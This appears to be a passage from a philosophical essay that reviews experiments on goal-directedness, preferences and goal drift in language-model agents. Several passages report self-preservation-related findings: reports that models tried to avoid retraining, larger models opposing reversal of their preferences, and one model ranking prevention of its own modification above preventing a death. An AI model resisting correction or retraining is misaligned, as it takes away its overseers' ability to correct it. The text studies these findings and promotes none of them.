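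Sekatskaya's main evidence is that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims often conflict. If a friend asks what you think of their mediocre novel, you can't be both completely honest and as encouraging as they would like. No fixed rule settles every such case, so she thinks a model has to keep track of what its users want and why. She asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons couldn't also respond to its own.

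For steps and plans, the claim is easy to accept. The trip agent books a different flight when the airline cancels one, and would have kept the original if the airline hadn't. The claim may also be true for tasks, if the agent would decline to book a flight for someone with measles. But acting differently in a single alternative situation is a very low standard. An agent could meet it by refusing whenever a message contained the word "measles", while still booking a flight for a client who described a highly contagious rash. Fischer and Ravizza themselves required more for moral responsibility, including an understandable pattern in the reasons the agent recognises. Experimenters could look for such a pattern by varying how dangerous the illness was and, separately, how the client described it.

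The example of the novel doesn't show that models can revise their values. A model that balances honesty against kindness is applying two values that its trainers gave it, just as a judge can balance privacy against free speech without changing the law. Judges sometimes change the law gradually, because later courts treat their decisions as precedents. An agent that recorded its decisions and used them in later cases might slowly change what honesty required of it, but a model that forgets each conversation has no precedents to build on.

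The answer to Sekatskaya's question depends on what makes a reason the system's own. If it is enough that training has given the model values that guide its actions, then considerations that bear on those values could be its own reasons. If the outcome also has to matter to the model, then responding to users' reasons is poor evidence that it has reasons of its own, because it could respond as indifferently as the clerk who notices a rail strike for a stranger. Sekatskaya also points to reports that models have tried to avoid retraining. If those reports show that a model has values, they show that it protects those values rather than revises them.

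She expects that only future systems with lasting memories and a stable *personality frame* could develop their own characters, and she does not claim that current models can. The frame consists of an agent's basic reasoning abilities, lasting preferences and higher-order goals. Such an agent could change itself freely if the change fitted its frame and came from its own higher-order goals rather than from its programmers overriding it. This resembles Frankfurt's view, and the regress can stop at the frame.

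But if only changes that fit the frame are free, an agent with a serious flaw in its frame might never be able to correct it freely. People sometimes do manage this. A man brought up to think obedience is the highest virtue may reject that belief after the authorities he obeys imprison his friend. Sekatskaya could answer that the man's loyalty to his friend was also part of his frame, and that he used one part of it to correct another. If so, an agent can freely correct its frame only if the frame contains values that can conflict and the agent can learn from the conflict. The trip agent would come close to this if it refused the client with measles, questioned and revised one of its developers' rules for the same reason, and then followed the revised rule with clients who had never mentioned measles.

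## What do experiments show about the goals of language-model agents?

The break-in at Hugging Face happened once, so we can't tell from it what the agents would have done with different instructions or training. Experimenters can repeat a small task many times and change one thing at a time. They have done this with goals people gave an agent, preferences nobody gave it, and goals it had to choose.

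### Finding the way through a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers instructed it to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. It saw the whole grid as text and chose to move up, down, left or right at each step. The researchers compared its moves with the best ones available, a tougher standard than the comparison with chance that MacDermott and colleagues proposed.

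Every move the agent made in grids without walls was a best move, compared with 66.6% of its moves in full mazes. The share also fell from 97.3% in grids of 7 by 7 squares to 78.7% in grids of 15 by 15. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference. We would expect these results from an agent heading for the goal square, but not from one with a habit of turning right.

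The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with making progress in games. The agent still reached the goal square in 98.9% of the runs without the door, so the instruction clearly steered it, but the key also influenced its moves.

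### What a probe can and cannot show

An agent that goes the wrong way may have a different goal, be mistaken about where things are, or be unable to work out the route. These can all produce the same behavior, so Arghal and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity with probes, small programs like the one that read the board from Othello-GPT.

Researchers train a probe on many cases where they know the relevant fact, such as where the goal square is, and then test it on new cases. If the probe does much better than guessing, the activity contains information about that fact.

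In the maze study, the main probe took the model's activity and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was in that square. It was right about 70% of the time. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids, though it was much worse at locating walls. Combining its predictions gave a rough map of where the model seemed to place things. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on this map.

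That suggests that many of the agent's mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the grid, and that it was still trying to reach the goal. But some of the matches would have occurred by chance, because there are only four moves and often more than one is best. The agent's moves also generally fit the real grid slightly better than they fit the map, perhaps because the researchers made the map place the goal in a single square when the model's own information was less precise.

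Other probes tested for planned moves. The best probe predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time from its activity just before it began to reason, and 66.5% of the time from its activity just after reasoning. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity contained some information about its route several moves ahead, but the probes did not come close to recovering the complete route.

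A probe can mislead in two ways. A powerful enough probe could take the positions of the agent and the goal and solve the maze itself. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by trying larger probes, which did no better overall. The more serious problem is that a probe may find information the network never uses, which is why researchers edited Othello-GPT's activity.

Similar edits gave weak results in the maze study. Arghal and colleagues copied in activity from runs where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect. It is therefore still unclear whether the map the probes found guides the model's moves.

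Even a successful edit would not show that the agent aims at the goal square, because an agent told to avoid the square would also need to represent its position. Experimenters could test for the difference by giving the agent each instruction on the same grids. Its map of the grid should stay the same, while whatever works as its goal should change. Until someone does this, the best evidence for internal guidance in the maze agent is that it heads for the goal square wherever the researchers put it.

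### Drifting away from an assigned goal

The maze agent had to keep its goal for only a short time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) used much longer runs, some with over 100,000 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. It tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each played a portfolio manager with a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks suited that goal, and others suited a competing one, such as making a profit.

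The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent put into suitable stocks when nothing was distracting it, minus the share it put into them during the test. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score would be 0.2. The researchers sent the agents news reports and emails that favoured the competing goal. Agents simply told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Agents drifted very little when their instructions added that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other.

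The agents in the first version may not have been doing anything wrong. A human manager whose boss had asked for profits might read many emails from worried investors and reasonably conclude that the people she worked for now wanted something else. Arike and colleagues noticed that the messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, honest or harmless, qualities that developers train models to have. Researchers could test whether the agents were responding to reasons by keeping the number of emails the same and varying the quality of the arguments in them.

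This defence is weaker in another version of the experiment, where the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then return to that goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable stocks after the switch. But in the hardest condition, which had 64 rounds of profit-seeking and emails urging it to continue, it failed to sell many of the profitable stocks it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds, without any emails.

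Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the original instruction had become too distant. They replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one token repeated until the text was as long as before, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with gibberish. The more gibberish the record contained, the worse the agent did at returning to its goal. This suggests that agents drift because they copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

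If copying is the explanation, drift shows that an assigned goal can lose influence over an agent's behaviour, which matters for internal guidance. It doesn't show that the agent has assessed the goal and given it up, so it isn't evidence of authorship. The study explains how drift can happen, but it tested old models, so its scores are a poor guide to how much an agent of 2026 would drift.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

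Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that developers had not deliberately put into their models. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They made 23 models available by early 2025 choose the outcome they preferred from pairs of these descriptions. Each pair was presented in both orders, because models sometimes pick whichever option comes first.

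They then tried to find a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so each utility has an average, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ turns the result of the division into a probability. A result of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

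Suppose a model's average utility is 0 for a parrot, 1 for a bicycle and 2 for a holiday, and the spreads make the denominator equal to 1. The model should choose the bicycle over the parrot 84% of the time, the holiday over the bicycle also 84%, and the holiday over the parrot 98%. Researchers can therefore use utilities estimated from some pairs to predict the model's choices between others. No set of utilities would fit a model that preferred the holiday to the bicycle, the bicycle to the parrot, and the parrot to the holiday.

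In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes. Utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Probes could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

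No developer would have chosen some of these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not mean that current models actively resist such changes.

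Later researchers found the same sort of order in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, for choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the paper argues that there is a gap between these utilities and what models do. This matters because an agent can have a preference without having a goal. A person may prefer sunny days to wet ones without doing anything about it. Likewise, a model that always chooses a parrot over other animals has the goal of getting a parrot only if it would take steps to get one.

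### Do the preferences survive a change of setting?

Mazeika and colleagues had found that the preferences persisted through translation and rewording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a bigger change by varying the task the models were doing when they chose. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among 50 outcomes, either directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

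The broad order hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two settings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But about 61% of outcomes moved significantly up or down the ranking between at least two settings. Exchange rates were less stable still. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any setting was about two and a half times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from being modified above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings.

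In a separate test, one of the models ranked countries for qualities such as beauty and democracy. The setting made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while rewording did so in only 10%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats wording as a bigger problem, citing earlier findings that both wording and the order of the options affect models' judgements. It proposes that a single model's choices may come from several rankings instead of one.

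These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4o places a fixed value on a human life. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models have some preferences, because the broad order of the ranking stayed the same. Trhlik and colleagues also accept that they cannot tell whether a new setting changed what the model preferred or only its guess about what the user wanted. A speechwriter, for example, can argue for higher taxes on Monday and lower ones on Tuesday without changing her own mind. One way to separate these possibilities would be to let the model affect an outcome while it writes the essay, and see whether it acts on the ranking in the essay.

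If models do have such preferences, the origin of those preferences is independent only in the sense that nobody chose them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had preferences more like one another's, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much the same texts.

### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from 2025 three times each, telling them that they had no external task and could "do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles. The model could save notes for itself and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply.

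In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. OpenAI's o3, for example, studied how ants find routes. It invented an algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that marks bad routes, wrote a program to test the idea, and found four mistakes in the program by working through it. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its next action would be to message the operator, but it read its notes about itself first. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

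The models differed sharply. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 led to projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 led to philosophy, while Grok 4 did one of each kind. The agreement between runs is less impressive than it looks, because Szeider used settings that made the models nearly always choose the most likely next word. A model that started from the same instructions would therefore tend to go the same way. The instructions also gave the agent a task of sorts, since they described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore.

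Still, nobody asked o3 to think about ants. It adopted an aim, kept to it for ten cycles and corrected its work to fit that aim. This is good evidence of internal guidance, and it meets the part of authorship that requires adopting an aim.

A smaller model did much less when free to choose its own tasks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes, without scoring, the behavior of an agent built from Qwen3-4B (2025) that proposed its own tasks and could read and write files. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, and several programs that check for perfect squares. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and then proposed the same one again. It explored its files only when the instructions encouraged it to, and then it often kept rereading the same ones. When a user asked for something more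 original, its next task was different, but it didn't save the advice, so the effect soon wore off.

The agent could propose a task and carry it out, but it showed little sign of assessing whether another program for checking squares was worth writing. Some of the repetition occurred because the agent lost track of its earlier tasks. The tasks were most varied when Nachkov and colleagues encouraged it to record each task, its actions and the result.

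### Choosing which potion to brew

Unlike the studies above, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, 175 of whom played a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to attempt and then guesses its recipe, which has two ingredients for the easier potions and four for the harder ones. After 144 turns, the player takes a surprise test on all six. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on the results of psychology experiments. Each model played 50 times.

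People successfully brewed the potion they were attempting in 40% of their free turns and got 64% right in the test. They tended to learn one recipe after another and then practise them in rotation, although nobody paid them for learning. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the free turns but did worse in the test, because they had mostly kept brewing potions they already knew. Claude and Centaur did poorly throughout. Gemini came closest to the human pattern and was nearly perfect in the test, but its behaviour varied much less between runs than people's did from person to person.

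Gemini, Claude and Centaur were also more likely than people to favour the first potion listed. In Sandis's terms, the potion's position was a reason why they picked it, but presumably not a reason for which they picked it.

These differences were hard to remove. Letting the models reason before each choice raised their scores, but GPT-5 and Qwen3 kept choosing potions in much the same way. Telling the models to act like the human participants had little effect, as did replacing the potions and ingredients with invented words. Molinaro and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the same on-screen game as the people, and their conclusions did not change.

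The study's main question was whether these models can stand in for people, and it shows that they do so poorly. It doesn't show that they lack goals. GPT-5 may have been trying to succeed as often as possible, and brewing the same potion again is a sensible way to do that. The game tests whether a player can adopt a goal from a menu, but neither the models nor the people had a chance to question the options, so it can't show whether they would.

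### Imitation, prompts, character or inability?

One of several simpler explanations that could account for seemingly goal-directed behaviour is that the model is only continuing a text as such texts usually go. This fits the useless key and the small agent's calculators and square-checkers, which are standard exercises for people learning to program. It explains the potion game badly, because many of the people worked through the possible recipes in order and the models hardly did. Even Centaur, whose makers had trained it to respond like a person, did not choose potions as people do. Imitation would be an even worse explanation if an agent kept to an unusual goal in an invented world, where nothing it had read made that goal likely, and found new ways to reach it when experimenters blocked the old ones. Imitation also mostly explains where a tendency came from, and a goal acquired through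 imitation can still guide an agent.

The prompt could also be responsible. It clearly matters a great deal, as the school essays and the small agent's dependence on its instructions show. But all six of Szeider's models had the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why GPT-5 built things while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy. A good test would remove the talk of exploration and allow more randomness. The prompt would be the better explanation of Claude's philosophy if Claude then started writing software, and a poor one if it kept writing philosophy.

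The difference between models suggests that their training gave them different characters. Szeider thinks GPT-5 and o3 have a strong trained bias towards completing tasks. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing a model before and after the training stage that makes it an assistant. The explanation would be less plausible if the model already had the tendency before that stage, or kept it after being trained towards a different character. A trained character is compatible with internal guidance, but it counts against independent origin when the developers intended it, and it makes authorship harder to establish.

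Inability is a different sort of explanation, because it can make an agent with a goal look as if it had none. The maze agent's mistakes may be an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, so its poor results with potions don't show that it was unable to learn recipes of that kind. Researchers can test for inability by assigning the goal directly. If GPT-5 can learn all six recipes when told to, its repetition in the free turns was a preference. If it can't, it may have kept brewing one potion because it could not work out the others. The maze study already rules out inability as the reason the agent wandered towards the useless key, because that agent was able to reach the goal.

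No single explanation covers all the results, but the one that fits best is that training gives each model certain tendencies and the prompt affects which of them appear. Some of those tendencies could still be goals in the sense of internal guidance.

### Why these experiments do not reach stake

One episode in Szeider's runs comes closer to authorship than anything else in these studies. Claude Opus 4.1 had connected its own situation with Gödel's theorems, and the operator questioned the connection. The agent wrote that this revealed its "tendency toward aesthetic rather than rigorous connections", and turned to scientific theories instead. It seems to have assessed its work and changed course for a reason, but it might have accepted a bad objection just as quickly. An experimenter could test this by sending a good objection in some runs and an equally confident bad one in others. If the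 agent changed course only after the good objection, and applied the lesson to later projects without being reminded, there would be a fair case that it had revised a standard as well as a plan.

No such improvement would show whether the agent has a stake in the outcome. As with List's test, a system that didn't care about the outcome could make the same choices and contain the same information. When the agent fails, the flask stays empty and the next turn begins, but little happens to the agent itself. Experimenters could threaten the agent, for example by telling the portfolio manager that they would delete it if it lost money. If it then worked harder, it might only be treating deletion as an obstacle to its task, or writing what a frightened manager would write. Those who think that a stake comes from keeping oneself in existence would learn nothing from this, because technicians would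 still be keeping the agent in existence.

Those who think that a stake requires feeling might want to ask the agent whether it feels anything. Szeider tried something similar. He showed all six models the record of each of the 18 runs as if it were their own past, and had them rate their experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). GPT-5 rated its own records 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave theirs an average of 8.3. One of Gemini's records received ratings from 1 to 9, depending on which model read it.
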